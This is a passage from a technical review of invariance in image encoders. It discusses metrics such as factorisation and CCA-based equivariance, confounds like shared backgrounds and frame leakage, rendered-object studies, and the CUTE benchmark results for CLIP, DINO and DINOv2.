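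The 90% cut-off is arbitrary, so Lindsey and Issa also compute a version without it. It compares the covariance matrix C that p causes with the matrix D that the other parameters cause:

factorisation = 1 − tr(CD) / √(tr(C²) tr(D²))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Both versions tend to rise with the number of dimensions, because random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles. When analysing recordings from monkeys, they therefore also shuffle the object labels to see how high the score would be by chance. For artificial networks, they compare trained networks with an untrained one.

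Lindsey and Issa also used simulations to examine why factorisation matters even when a probe can already separate the objects. With noisy features and few training examples, probes did worse as the directions encoding two variables became more aligned. A factorised code makes identity easier to learn from a few photographs, which is often all a user has.

### Single units and whole layers

An earlier approach looked for invariance in individual units, meaning single numbers in the feature vector. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, say that a unit "fires" when its value passes a threshold, which they set so that it fires for 1% of random inputs. They find inputs that activate the unit almost as strongly as possible, transform them, for example by rotating them slightly, and count how often it still fires. The unit's score is

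S = L / G

where L is the firing rate for the transformed inputs and G the rate for random inputs. Dividing by G stops a unit that always fires from scoring well. With G at 1%, a score of 100 means that the unit always keeps firing, and a score of 1 means that it fires no more often than for random inputs.

Applying this to four mug pictures requires a much lower threshold, so that each unit fires for half of them. The first unit fires for mug A in both places, so its score is 1/0.5 = 2. The second fires for mugs on the desk but not on the lawn, so its score is 0.5/0.5 = 1, the same as chance. The average is 1.5, so the code scores lower just because it also records the place. Goodfellow and colleagues average only the best-scoring units, such as the top 20%, since, they note, a very useful network might use some units for orientation, others for position and others for identity.

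This unit-level score shows where in a network invariance arises, but it depends on how the information is divided among units. Rotating the mug vectors by 45 degrees preserves all distances, and a probe can still separate the mugs perfectly. But both units' responses now vary with the place, so neither scores above 1. Lindsey and Issa's scores therefore use directions in the whole feature space.

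*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) also compares whole layers, but to resolve a different ambiguity. When an image is moved or rotated, its features may change because the network has lost information or because it has stored the same information in another place. A layer is equivariant if a fixed linear map M turns the features of each original image into those of its transformed version, f(T(x)) ≈ M f(x). It is invariant if M leaves the features unchanged. The original mug features are equivariant to the change from desk to lawn, because reversing the sign of the second number turns every desk vector into the matching lawn vector.

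The method works on the grid of features that a layer computes across the image, before any pooling into one vector. Lin and colleagues do the following for the original images and their transformed versions:

1. They arrange the layer's outputs in a matrix with one row per grid position and one column for each combination of image and channel.
2. They keep the main directions, which together explain 99% of the variance, to remove noise.
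3. They use canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of the original features and of the transformed features that correlate as strongly as possible. The i-th pair has weights wᵢ and vᵢ and correlation ρᵢ.

The scores are

equivariance = mean of ρᵢ

invariance = mean of ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|

High correlations mean that the information is preserved in some linear form. The invariance score is high only if the same weights recover that information before and after the transformation. Lin and colleagues checked both scores on cases with known answers. Identical features scored close to 1 on both, and random features scored close to 0. Shifted, scaled or rotated features kept an equivariance score above 0.85, but their invariance score dropped sharply.

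In ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from 0.11 to 0.34. Even the deepest layer was far from invariant, although the images were rotated by at most 15 degrees and shifted by at most 5%. The method detects only linear relationships and leaves out the class token, which many systems use for search. It also doesn't compare different objects, so it cannot show whether the remaining changes in the features are large enough to make a system mistake one mug for another.

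### Missing baselines and shared backgrounds

A high cosine similarity between photographs of the same object doesn't establish invariance, because photographs of unrelated objects can also have a high similarity. Random vectors with d dimensions have a similarity near 0, typically within about 1/√d, or 0.04 when d is 768. But real encoders produce vectors that lie in a narrow cone, which raises the similarity between unrelated inputs. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) describes this for text encoders, where unrelated texts still have a large positive similarity that varies by encoder. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares similarities between Transformer representations of several kinds of data with those between random vectors. For image-text encoders, Restrepo et al. (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings*,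 expect a narrower cone for medical images, which resemble one another more than everyday photographs do.

Adding a third number to the mug vectors, equal to 10 in every picture, reproduces the problem. The two pictures of mug A then have a similarity of 0.92, but the pictures of the two different mugs on the desk have a similarity of 0.98. Distances and variances do not change. The control is to report similarities between different objects that resemble one another alongside those for the same object. Subtracting the average vector before computing similarities also helps, and here it restores the original values of −0.6 and 0.6.

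Shared backgrounds can raise a score even when the object contributes nothing. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) removed the objects from images and found that six models still predicted the missing object's class correctly 13.3% of the time on average. Running a test on the backgrounds alone shows how much of its score they could account for.

Masking the background does not fully isolate the object. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) always averaged features over the same object region and changed only the pixels outside it. Each query searched for objects of the same category, with matches from its own image excluded. Replacing the query object's surroundings with grey left ten encoders with between 28% and 67% of their original recall@1. The features inside the object region contained information from outside it, including from the grey fill. Queries that failed had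 shifted towards objects on plain backgrounds.

Part of that loss is legitimate, because a kitchen is evidence that an object is a toaster. In a search for individual objects in ILIAS photographs with the grey fill, a large DINOv2 model kept 98% of its recall@1, while a small version of its predecessor DINO kept only 20%. The grey fill cannot explain all of the loss, since pasting the object into a random real scene also lowered recall@1 for all ten encoders. A good control therefore keeps the object's pixels fixed and tries several natural backgrounds, or gives the competing object the same background as the query.

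### Video frames, easy distractors and narrow conditions

Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so using one to find the other requires very little invariance. The same problem affects probes when people randomly split frames between training and testing. *A View Independent Classification Framework for Yoga Postures* (2022) reports that such splits sometimes give 100% accuracy. In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022), splitting medical scans by image rather than by patient or scan volume raised the average score by 0.07 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

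Training on the earlier part of a video and testing on the later part only partly prevents leakage. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) tested a network that separates the colours of surfaces from the lighting. The network scored 17.65 decibels on random frames, 17.28 on later frames and 16.16 on new scenes. Later frames gave a higher score than new scenes because materials and lighting persist through a scene.

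Tests of individual objects need a different split from tests of categories. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), which examines recordings of signals over time, explains that a test of class recognition needs unseen subjects, while a test of recognising a known subject needs new recordings of that subject. A test of the mugs should therefore match photographs from separate sessions. Kotar and colleagues note that lighting does not change within a typical object video, so if each object has only one video, its identity and its lighting cannot be separated.

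Easy distractors inflate any encoder's scores. If we replace mug B with a lorry whose vectors are (−20, 2) and (−20, −2), recall@1 for the remaining mug rises from 0 to 100% and the identity share rises to 96%, although the mug's own features do not change. A matched-context distractor, which is a similar object in the same setting as the query, controls for this. Cvejic and colleagues use one in their triplet test. They also tested objects that differed in only one part, and CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 all had a sample success rate of exactly 0. Scores from collections with different distractors are not comparable, even if both are called recall@1.

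A narrow range of conditions has a similar effect. If the second photograph of each mug came from another corner of the desk, and its second number were 1.8 instead of −2, identity would explain 99% of the variance. The video test of Goodfellow and colleagues compared frames at most a twelfth of a second apart (five frames at 60 frames per second). This suits a study of early layers but gives no evidence about views of a mug from behind. A test can also cover less than the names of its conditions suggest. Lindsey and Issa simulate changes of camera viewpoint by cropping the image, and changes of lighting by adjusting its brightness, contrast and colours. A test should state the range of each condition and, where possible, show how the score falls as the change gets larger.

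### Dominant dimensions, layers and pooling

A cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so a few very large terms can determine the result. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found such "rogue dimensions" in language models by measuring each dimension's contribution to the sum. Siméoni and colleagues saw something similar in their 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model, where a few dimensions had exceptionally large values that grew through the layers and were consistent across images. If these dimensions hardly vary, they push all similarities towards 1, much like the constant 10 in the mug vectors.

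Siméoni and colleagues found that standard rescaling methods, such as batch normalisation or PCA, effectively address the problem. Another option is to change the similarity measure instead of the features. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found that, for encoders whose vectors crowd together, measures based on ranks or absolute differences beat cosine similarity because a few large values cannot dominate them.

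Rescaling can change the result, though. Dividing each coordinate of the original mug vectors by its standard deviation turns them into the corners of a square, (±1, ±1). The identity share rises from 20% to 50%, and every picture is now equally close to the same mug in the other place and the other mug in the same place. It seems best to report results both before and after rescaling, and to calculate the scaling from photographs not used in the test.

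The layer and the pooling method can also change the result considerably. On INSTRE, a collection of 27,293 images for testing retrieval of particular objects, Meivar and Avidan measured an mAP of 46.3% for a supervised encoder when they averaged its patch vectors and 54.8% when they used its class token. A researcher who tries many combinations and reports the best one on the test photographs will overstate invariance. Choosing the layer and pooling method on separate photographs, or reporting several combinations, guards against this. Lindsey and Issa average most of their results over a network's last five layers.

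Comparisons between encoders may be more robust than the scores. Meivar and Avidan ranked their ten encoders by how much accuracy each kept without the background, and the ranking barely changed with the pooling method (rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.99). It also largely held when they replaced the nearest-neighbour search with a linear probe (0.87).

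## Experiments with rendered objects

A rendered image is a picture that graphics software computes from a three-dimensional model. The experimenter can turn a model mug by five degrees without changing the lamp, the background or the camera. *MAPS* (2026), a collection for testing vision networks, gives separate control of nine settings: the background's hue and saturation; the camera's distance, roll, elevation and azimuth (its horizontal angle); and the light's power, elevation and azimuth. Software can also render every combination of object and setting, which makes crossed designs routine.

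### Object style against viewpoint

Aubry and Russell carried out the founding study in 2015. They rendered 2,896 models of chairs, cars, sofas, beds and toilets, each from 36 directions around a circle. In separate runs, they kept the objects facing the camera and changed only their position in the frame or their size. They call the choice of model within a category "style", which here is effectively the object's identity.

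They then split the variance of the features into a part due to style, a part due to viewpoint and a residual, which here is the part of the viewpoint effect that varies from object to object.

The following results come from three late layers of AlexNet: pool5, which ends the convolutional part of the network, and fc6 and fc7, which then combine information from the whole picture.

| Share of AlexNet's feature variance | pool5 | fc6 | fc7 |
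|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 26.4% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Style | 28.2% | 40.3% | 49.4% |
| Residual | 45.0% | 40.3% | 35.0% |

By fc7, style explains almost half the variance, compared with about 3% if the labels were shuffled. The rest is variation within objects, so the features are not strictly invariant. In VGG, a network that classifies objects more accurately, style explains more of the variance at fc7 (56.2%) and viewpoint explains less (12.3%).

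"Viewpoint" in this table averages the runs for rotation, position and size. *Supplementary material for ICCV submission 667* gives the separate figures. Averaged over the five categories, the share due to position fell from 42% at pool5 to 19% at fc7, while the share due to rotation fell only from 17% to 11%. Most of the decline in the viewpoint share therefore comes from tolerance to changes in position, which is easier to achieve than tolerance to rotation.

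The categories also differ greatly. These are the shares at fc7 when only the direction of view changes:

| Category | Rotation | Style | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 26.8% | 32.3% | 40.9% |
| Sofas | 9.8% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Beds | 6.9% | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| Toilets | 6.9% | 54.2% | 38.9% |
| Chairs | 4.1% | 60.9% | 34.9% |

The result for chairs is good partly because the chair models are more diverse, which raises the share for style. Such percentages depend on the collection of objects as well as the network.

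We can also use the split to test relative invariance on a hard comparison. Two pictures of one car from different angles differ in the viewpoint part and the residual, while pictures of two cars from the same angle differ in the style part and the residual. If viewpoint has the larger share, the same car from another angle is on average further away in feature space than a different car from the same angle. This was the case for cars at pool5, where rotation accounted for 36.0% and style for 19.7%. At fc7, style had a slightly larger share than rotation. For chairs, style had a much larger share at every layer.

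The training task also matters. Aubry and Russell tested a second network with AlexNet's design, trained to recognise places instead of objects. When they varied the colour of the background, its share in AlexNet fell from 17.3% at pool5 to 14.4% at fc7, but in the places network it rose from 24.3% to 35.1%. This fits the theoretical argument that training removes only what the task doesn't need, since a background is useful evidence about a place.

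Aubry and Russell checked their conclusions on photographs from ETH-80, which shows ten objects in each of eight categories from 41 directions. In AlexNet, rotation's share fell from 35.4% at pool5 to 29.5% at fc7, while style's rose from 21.6% to 30.5%. The trends match those in the renderings but are weaker, and the two shares are almost equal at fc7.

They also matched 1,000 photographs of chairs to the renderings by feature similarity. The best-matching rendering faced within 20 degrees of the right direction for 60% of the photographs with pool5 features, but only 26% with fc7 features. The later layer, fc7, had lost much of the information about which way the chair faced, or at least that information no longer had much effect on the comparison.

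### Mirror images

Aubry and Russell noticed that AlexNet's fc6 features hardly change when an object's left and right are swapped, which explains part of this tolerance to viewpoint. In pool5, by contrast, the features of a chair facing left are far from those of a chair facing right.

In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues traced the cause. They rendered 25 objects in each of nine categories from nine directions, running from one profile to the other. For each layer, they tabulated the distances between views and correlated the table with its left-right reversal. The correlation is high if a layer distinguishes a profile from a front view but responds similarly to both profiles.

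For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the correlation stayed below 0.1 throughout AlexNet's convolutional layers and then jumped above 0.6 at fc6. It stayed low for fruit and flowers, which had no clear plane of symmetry. In an untrained AlexNet, the correlation did not jump this way.

Farzmahdi and colleagues explain this in two steps. Training on symmetric objects leads the convolutional layers to respond to a mirrored picture with a mirrored pattern of activity. The next layer, fc6, then pools that pattern across the whole picture, which discards the difference between left and right. When they replaced fc6 with a plain average over positions, they got a very similar result.

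A network can have this invariance without representing three-dimensional shape. It works because the left profile of a symmetric object is the mirror image of its right profile, so it does not help when a mug turns by 40 degrees. It might even make the network confuse a left shoe with a right shoe, which are mirror images but different objects.

### Do the views of an object collapse?

A falling share for viewpoint is compatible with both arrangements DiCarlo and Cox described, in which the views of an object either shrink to a point or form a flat sheet. Bakry, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2015), in *Digging Deep into the Layers of CNNs*, investigated which of these AlexNet produces. They used photographs of tabletop objects on a turntable instead of renderings, because they needed closely spaced views. They kept 34 of the 51 categories, leaving out those, such as plain balls, whose views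 all look the same. The test objects and the test camera height did not appear in the training data.

At fc6, a linear classifier classified the object's category correctly about 90% of the time, and a regression could still recover its pose with an accuracy of about 63%, although AlexNet had never been trained on pose. Bakry and colleagues also predicted category and pose from each picture's nearest neighbours. When they increased the number of neighbours from one to nine, category accuracy hardly changed in fc6 and fc7, but pose accuracy fell steadily. This is to be expected if the views of each object stay together but remain spread out.

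Only the output layer, which has one score per class, came close to collapse. After Bakry and colleagues retrained the network on the categories in their photographs, the views of an object at this layer shrank to roughly a line. Pose accuracy was still just under 50%.

Bakry and colleagues conclude that AlexNet separates the sets of views without collapsing them, except in its last layer. This seems right for the layers that people use as features. But their classifiers separated categories, so the result doesn't establish that AlexNet separates the views of two similar mugs.

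Newer encoders also keep information about viewpoint. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) found that the early and middle layers of four kinds of encoder represent it well for photorealistic scenes. Most of the encoders lose this information towards the final layers, but DINOv3 does not.

In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) measured how precisely a linear rule can estimate the direction of view. Each rendered scene has a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moves, the software adjusts its aim and focal length to keep the spheres' centres on the same two pixels. This leaves only perspective, shading and shadows as cues to the direction.

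The average error for DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP was 3 degrees or less on new scenes along familiar camera paths, compared with 90 degrees for guessing. It was between 6 and 8 degrees at camera positions well outside the training range. Ding also trained a small network on measurements of the spheres and their shadows. This network did about as well on familiar paths, but its error outside the range was 63 degrees, so the encoders' features contain more information than these few measurements.

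If features were strictly invariant to viewpoint, no rule could recover the direction from them. But Ding used patches at the two spheres, in layers before the last, so the summary vector that a search engine compares may contain less information about the direction.

### Invariance, factorisation and the brain

If features retain information about viewpoint, that information could make the object harder to identify. Lindsey and Issa placed rendered objects on natural backgrounds and varied the object's pose, the background, the camera's viewpoint and the lighting. They scored a large set of networks on invariance and on factorisation, the degree to which changing one parameter moves the features in directions that changing the others does not. The set included supervised classifiers, self-supervised networks such as SimCLR and MoCo, and networks trained on other tasks, such as adding colour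 to grey pictures.

They then compared the networks with 12 datasets from macaques and people, covering nerve-cell recordings, brain scans and behaviour in recognising objects. They wanted to find out whether the networks that best match brains and behaviour ignore a condition or keep it separate.

| Scene parameter | Usual effect of training on invariance | Do more invariant networks match better? | Do more factorised networks match better? |
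|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Rises | Yes | Yes |
| Lighting | Rises | Yes | Yes |
| Object pose | Falls | No | Yes |
| Camera viewpoint | Falls | No | Yes |

Trained networks had higher factorisation than untrained ones for all four parameters. But they were usually less invariant to pose, in that turning the object changed their features more, relative to everything else that changes them. This is close to the opposite of what the strongest form of the conjecture predicts for pose.

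Accuracy at naming objects does not explain the link between factorisation and the brain. When Lindsey and Issa used a network's accuracy to predict how closely it matches the brain, adding its factorisation score improved the predictions. They also found that the results for pose and viewpoint held in natural films, where they treated frames 200 milliseconds apart as small changes of view.

Lindsey and Issa point out that these are correlations, but they also ran a more direct test on recordings from monkeys. They shifted the average response to each object so that the differences between objects lined up with the variation within objects. This reduced factorisation but left invariance unchanged. Linear classifiers were then much worse at telling 64 objects apart, so invariance alone could not explain their earlier success.

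The tests support only limited conclusions about viewpoint and lighting, because they simulated changes with crops and colour adjustments like those used to train SimCLR and MoCo. Matching the brain is also a different goal from finding pictures of the right mug. A factorised code is not enough for that search if it ranks pictures by raw distance.

A mathematical result gives reason to expect factorised features in encoders that cope with new combinations of properties. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider linear probes trained on only some combinations, such as three of the four pairings of two mugs and two places. They require the probes to classify every combination correctly, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted combinations they were trained on. For properties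 with two values and a standard training method, they prove that each feature vector must be a sum of one part per property, and that changing one property must move the vector at right angles to the movement caused by changing any other.

A sum of this kind has no residual in Aubry and Russell's split. The mug example, where a probe trained on the desk failed on the lawn, lacked the right angles. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP, SigLIP and DINO only partly have this structure, and that encoders with more of it did better on unfamiliar combinations. They acknowledge that requiring identical probabilities is an idealisation, so a partial fit is about the most one could hope for.

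### Turning the camera in small steps

Averages over all directions can hide a few views at which the features jump. Michalkiewicz and colleagues looked for such views by comparing each one with its neighbours. If N(v) is the set of views within a fixed distance of view v, in position and angle, then

instability(v) = mean over u in N(v) of [1 − cos(f(v), f(u))]

The score is 0 if small camera movements don't change the direction of the feature vector, but it has no baseline from other objects.

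They tested nine encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, DINO, DINOv2, MAE, DreamSim, ConvNeXt, DeiT III and a transformer trained with sharpness-aware minimisation. They used two collections of images. CO3D consists of videos that people took while walking around about 19,000 real objects. ABO has 72 renderings of each of 8,200 household products, at steps of five degrees. The elevation and lighting of the ABO renderings also vary. If they vary between neighbouring images of one product, some of the jumps may not come from the five-degree step.

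Michalkiewicz and colleagues call a view unstable if its score is above the 97th percentile for that encoder and collection. In ABO, this threshold therefore labels about 17,700 of the 590,400 views unstable, however stable the encoder is. The method can find an encoder's least stable views, but their number doesn't measure the encoder's overall stability.

The threshold also affects the agreement between encoders. Michalkiewicz and colleagues measured the overlap between two encoders' sets of views as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 0.99 for stable views, but any two sets that each contain 97% of the views must overlap by at least 0.94, so this figure is not very informative. Splitting the unstable views into two kinds, which they call accidental and out-of-distribution, gives more useful figures. Out-of-distribution views are those that are rare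 in the training pictures.

### Accidental and uncommon views

In an accidental view, the camera happens to line up with the object in a way that hides its shape. For example, a framed painting seen exactly edge-on looks like a thin strip that could belong to any painting with the same frame, so no encoder can identify the painting from it. Such views occur in real life and resemble the special directions in the impossibility proofs, from which two different objects give the same image.

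An encoder's output can reasonably change quickly near a view that hides the canvas, because a small turn brings the canvas into sight and shows which painting it is. The output of the ideal encoder from information theory would also change abruptly there.

Uncommon views are a fairer test, because the object's shape is visible and a better-trained encoder might recognize it. Michalkiewicz and colleagues give the example of a mattress seen from the front, which can look like a closed laptop. They suggest that the training pictures contain many more closed laptops than mattresses seen from that angle.

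The average overlap between encoders supports this distinction: it was 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for uncommon ones. Geometry determines the accidental views, so they are largely the same for every encoder, while the uncommon ones depend more on how each encoder was trained.

The kind of view makes a large difference to CLIP's ability to name the category of an object.

| Test of CLIP | Stable | Uncommon | Accidental |
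|---|---|---|---|
| ABO, right name among the top five | 68.74% | 42.56% | 3.00% |
| CO3D, right name first | 78.58% | 68.45% | 48.36% |
| ABO, linear probe | 89.62% | 73.97% | 63.19% |

The first two rows use CLIP's standard method, which compares the picture's vector with the vectors of category names. CLIP's features still contain useful information about the category in accidental views, despite the drop to 3.00%. A probe trained on those features, and tested on other objects, reached 63.19% with a single guess, perhaps because it learned that a thin strip is usually a painting. The 3.00% therefore partly reflects a poor match between odd pictures and category names.

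The labels are also rough. Michalkiewicz and colleagues sorted the unstable views automatically by clustering their features into two groups. On a set of views, half of which a human annotator had labeled accidental, the automatic labels matched the annotator's in 78.3% of cases on average. For CLIP they matched in only 68.84%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In all of these tests, the network has to identify a category. *Same Space or Not* (2026) comes closer to testing whether an encoder can recognize that two views show the same scene. Each of its 1,000 questions has four views, one of which contradicts the others, for instance because two objects have swapped places. The encoder's answer is the view whose features are, on average, least similar to those of the other three. CLIP encoders scored between 19.0% and 21.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and none reached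 10% on swapped objects. Relative invariance therefore fails for changes this small, because something other than the contradiction, most likely the camera's position, must have determined which view's features differed most.

How encoders rank by stability depends on the test. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compared patch features across views of an object and found DINOv3 the most stable, followed by DINOv2 and DINO, with SigLIP 2 well behind. But DINOv2 came last and SigLIP did relatively well in the rotation test of *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, which compared one vector per image. These results are compatible because the tests use different features and different changes, but neither test gives a general ranking.

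### Searching for the worst view

Older work searches directly for views that make a network fail. Alcorn and colleagues argued in 2019 that strange poses of familiar objects easily fool neural networks. The ViewFool method (2022) automated the search for such viewpoints.

*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) increased the number of objects from 100 to 1,000 and produced ImageNet-V+, a test set of nearly 100,000 images from viewpoints that cause errors. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) used this test set to evaluate large vision-language models as well as traditional classifiers.

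A search like this proves that bad views exist, but not that they are common. An encoder could fail from a few directions that no photographer would choose and work well from all the others. Full sweeps of the settings are better for estimating how often failures occur, and *MAPS* makes them possible for its nine settings. In one example, the hue of the background and the camera's azimuth changed how confidently networks recognised a strawberry, and the difficult combinations differed between networks.

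### From renderings to photographs

Rendered pictures usually omit much of what changes between real photographs. Aubry and Russell's objects had matte surfaces, so their pictures lacked highlights like those on a glazed mug, which depend on both the lamp and the mug's shape. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) reserves a separate part of the feature vector for shadows and reflections because they depend on both the lighting and the scene.

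A rendering also has no sensor noise or lens faults unless someone adds them, so even a perfect score on renderings would not show that features stay the same when these vary between photographs. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) examines how camera settings and file processing affect features.

Renderings and photographs at least overlap in feature space. *SynGallery* (2026) plotted DINOv3 features of rendered paintings, catalogue photographs and ordinary photographs of the real paintings. The ordinary photographs often fell near the catalogue ones and in regions that the renderings also covered. This is weak evidence, because the plot reduces the features to two dimensions, which can distort the distances between them.

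Effects that are clear in renderings are often weaker in photographs. This happened with ETH-80, and again when Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a single feature vector whether a view was unstable. The classifier was right for 82% to 97% of the ABO renderings, depending on the encoder, but for only 72% to 77% of the CO3D video frames. The researchers attribute the difference to backgrounds, lighting, objects that block the view, and the camera itself.

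Ding's experiments suggest that simple shapes may be as much of a problem as missing noise. In scenes with two spheres, moving the camera changed the features in nearly the same way every time. The difference between the two spheres' features moved along a single plane shared by all scenes, which explained 69% of the variation due to the camera in DINOv2. When Ding replaced the spheres with scans of real household objects under realistic lighting, none of the eight models tested still had a shared plane. Each pair of objects had its own plane, and the features still encoded the camera's direction, but a rule learned from one pair no longer worked for the next.

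## Photographs of the same object in different light, poses and places

Kotar and colleagues photographed 180 objects under every combination of conditions. Their collection, CUTE, contains 100 photographs of each object, 18,000 in all. The objects belong to 50 categories, including apples, forks, ceramic mugs and screwdrivers. Ten categories have ten objects each, and the other forty have two each.

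In a studio, Kotar and colleagues placed each object on a turntable and took a picture about every 15 degrees, which gave 24 poses. They used four lighting settings: a lamp panel to the left, to the right or behind the object, and all the panels off. They photographed every pose in every light, which made 96 studio photographs of each object. With the panels off, they made the exposure 32 times as long, so the pictures differ less in brightness than the scenes did. The remaining four photographs show the object in everyday places, indoors and outdoors. For these they used three models of iPhone as well as the studio camera.

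### The paired-object test

The main test uses two objects from each category, which Kotar and colleagues chose to be as similar as possible. For the everyday places, a group consists of eight photographs, four of each object. Each photograph in turn is the query, and the encoder picks the most similar of the other seven. Three of the seven show the right object, so a random choice would succeed 3/7 of the time, or 42.9%. (Kotar and colleagues loosely put chance at about 50%.)

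The lighting test works the same way, with four lights instead of four places and both objects in a similar pose. In the pose test, each group contains all 24 views of each object in one light. Of the 47 candidates, 23 show the right object, so a random choice has a 48.9% chance of being correct.

| Recall@1 | Everyday places | Lighting | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.9% | 42.9% | 48.9% |
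| DINO | 3.8% | 37.0% | 97.2% |
| CLIP | 13.3% | 38.8% | 98.2% |
| DINOv2 | 47.3% | 82.3% | 97.2% |
| DINO, background cropped | 37.8% | 63.0% | 96.5% |
| CLIP, background cropped | 59.5% | 75.0% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2, background cropped | 69.0% | 85.5% | 96.4% |

The 50 pairs give 400 everyday queries. Random choices would get about 171 of them right, while DINO gets 15 and CLIP gets 53.

The two objects appear in the same environments, so the candidates for each query include a distractor, a picture of the other object in the query's setting. Scores far below chance therefore show, as in the triplet test of Cvejic and colleagues, that the setting affects the features more than the object's identity does. An encoder that always ranked the distractor above the correct match would score 0. DINO scores close to 0, so relative invariance fails for almost every picture.

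DINOv2's rankings are probably not random, even though its 47.3% is close to chance. If the distractor came first in every search and the three right photographs came next, Recall@1 would be 0, but mean average precision (mAP) would be 64%, compared with 58% for a random order. DINOv2's mAP is 70.9%, so its features tend to rank the right object high. The object and the setting seem to have about equal weight, and either can determine which photograph comes first. DINO's mAP is only 52.6%, which means that wrong photographs other than the distractor often come before the right ones too.

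K-means clustering also fails to separate the objects cleanly. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) would be 1 if the groups matched the objects, about 0 by chance, and −0.17 if each group held two of the places regardless of the object. CLIP and DINO both average about −0.09, roughly halfway between chance and the split by place. DINOv2 averages 0.20, still far from 1.

### Similar pairs and varied groups

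These results depend heavily on how alike the objects are. Kotar and colleagues also ran the everyday test on the ten categories with ten objects each. A random guess is much less likely to be right in this version, because only 3 of 39 candidates are correct (7.7%), yet DINO's recall@1 rises from 3.8% to 80.4% and CLIP's from 13.3% to 82.5%. Kotar and colleagues suggest that the scores rise because the ten objects are more varied than the original pairs.

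Arithmetic supports them. Adding eight objects cannot make the original two easier to find, and those two account for a fifth of the queries. If DINO still misses nearly all of that fifth, it must find nearly all of the other eight objects to reach 80.4%. This assumes that the original pairs in these ten categories are about as hard as the rest. The everyday photographs of the extra objects might also have less closely matched backgrounds, which would make them easier for a different reason.

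So photographing a mug in a different place can change its DINO features more than replacing it with a nearly identical mug would, but usually less than replacing it with an ordinary different mug. Both scores are therefore correct for the same encoder. The second is relevant to someone looking for their own mug in a cupboard of assorted ones, and the first to a shop with a shelf of near-duplicates.

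### What removing the background changes

Kotar and colleagues also used a segmentation program to remove the background before encoding each picture. In the paired everyday test, this raised DINO's score from 3.8% to 37.8%, CLIP's from 13.3% to 59.5% and DINOv2's from 47.3% to 69.0%. Much of the failure therefore came from the surroundings rather than from changes in how the object itself looked. *OSCAR* (2026), which matches photographs of objects to rendered models, similarly found that replacing the background with grey generally improved the matches, especially for CLIP.

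Even with the background removed, DINOv2 picks the wrong one of two objects in almost a third of searches. The everyday photographs differ in light, viewpoint, distance and sometimes camera all at once, so this test doesn't show which of these differences causes the remaining errors.

The result also depends on whether the background is removed before or after encoding. Kotar and colleagues tested both, averaging DINOv2's patch vectors over the object each time. In everyday places, removing the background first scored 68.3%, while encoding the whole picture and then discarding the background patches scored 61.8%. This fits Meivar and Avidan's finding that patches inside an object also carry information from outside it. Under changes of light, however, removing the background first scored lower, at 83.0% compared with 89.0%. Segmentation errors may be the reason, since a bad outline changes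 the encoder's whole input if the background is removed first, but only adds or removes a few patches if it is removed afterwards.

An empty background can change the features too. Meivar, Kedem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resolution*, pasted the same cut-outs of rendered objects, pixel for pixel, onto grey canvases of different sizes. Each cut-out filled the whole of the smallest canvas but only 1/36 of the largest. Between these two canvases, the DINOv3 features of the same cut-out had an average cosine similarity of only 0.77.

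Meivar and colleagues measured how camera distance affects a search among 3,021 rendered objects. When the query and the candidates were shown from different distances, DINOv3 failed in 21.5% of searches. After they cropped both pictures tightly around the object, it failed in 4.0%. The crops from far away were still blurrier, so most of the original failures came from how much of the frame the object filled rather than from lost detail. This probably matters for everyday photographs too, because people rarely photograph an object from the same distance twice.

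The type of background also affects how well models recognise categories. *How Far Is Too Far?* tested 35 models on composite images, made by placing objects cut from photographs on backgrounds that suit them to varying degrees. Every model's accuracy fell as the background became less related to the object, with a drop of between 9 and 19 percentage points from the best-matched backgrounds to the worst. Natural scenes caused most of the decline, while some scenes with buildings or other signs of people had the opposite effect.

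The same experiments suggest how a background can outweigh an object that the encoder has detected. In some of one supervised encoder's failures, many individual patches still indicated the right category, but the class token, which summarizes the image, did not. These experiments test categories, so they don't show whether the patches would also distinguish two similar mugs.

### Changing the light

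CUTE's lighting test varies the lighting while keeping the object, its pose and the studio the same. DINO scores 37.0% and CLIP 38.8%, both below the 42.9% expected by chance. In these encoders, the features of two similar objects photographed under the same lighting are often closer than those of one object photographed under different lighting. DINOv2 scores 82.3%, with an mAP of 86.0%.

Part of the effect again comes from outside the object. Cropping the background raises recall@1 to 75.0% for CLIP and 63.0% for DINO, presumably because the panels also light the turntable and the backdrop. DINOv2's recall@1 rises slightly, to 85.5%, but its ARI falls from 0.54 to 0.40, so photographs of the two objects form less distinct groups.

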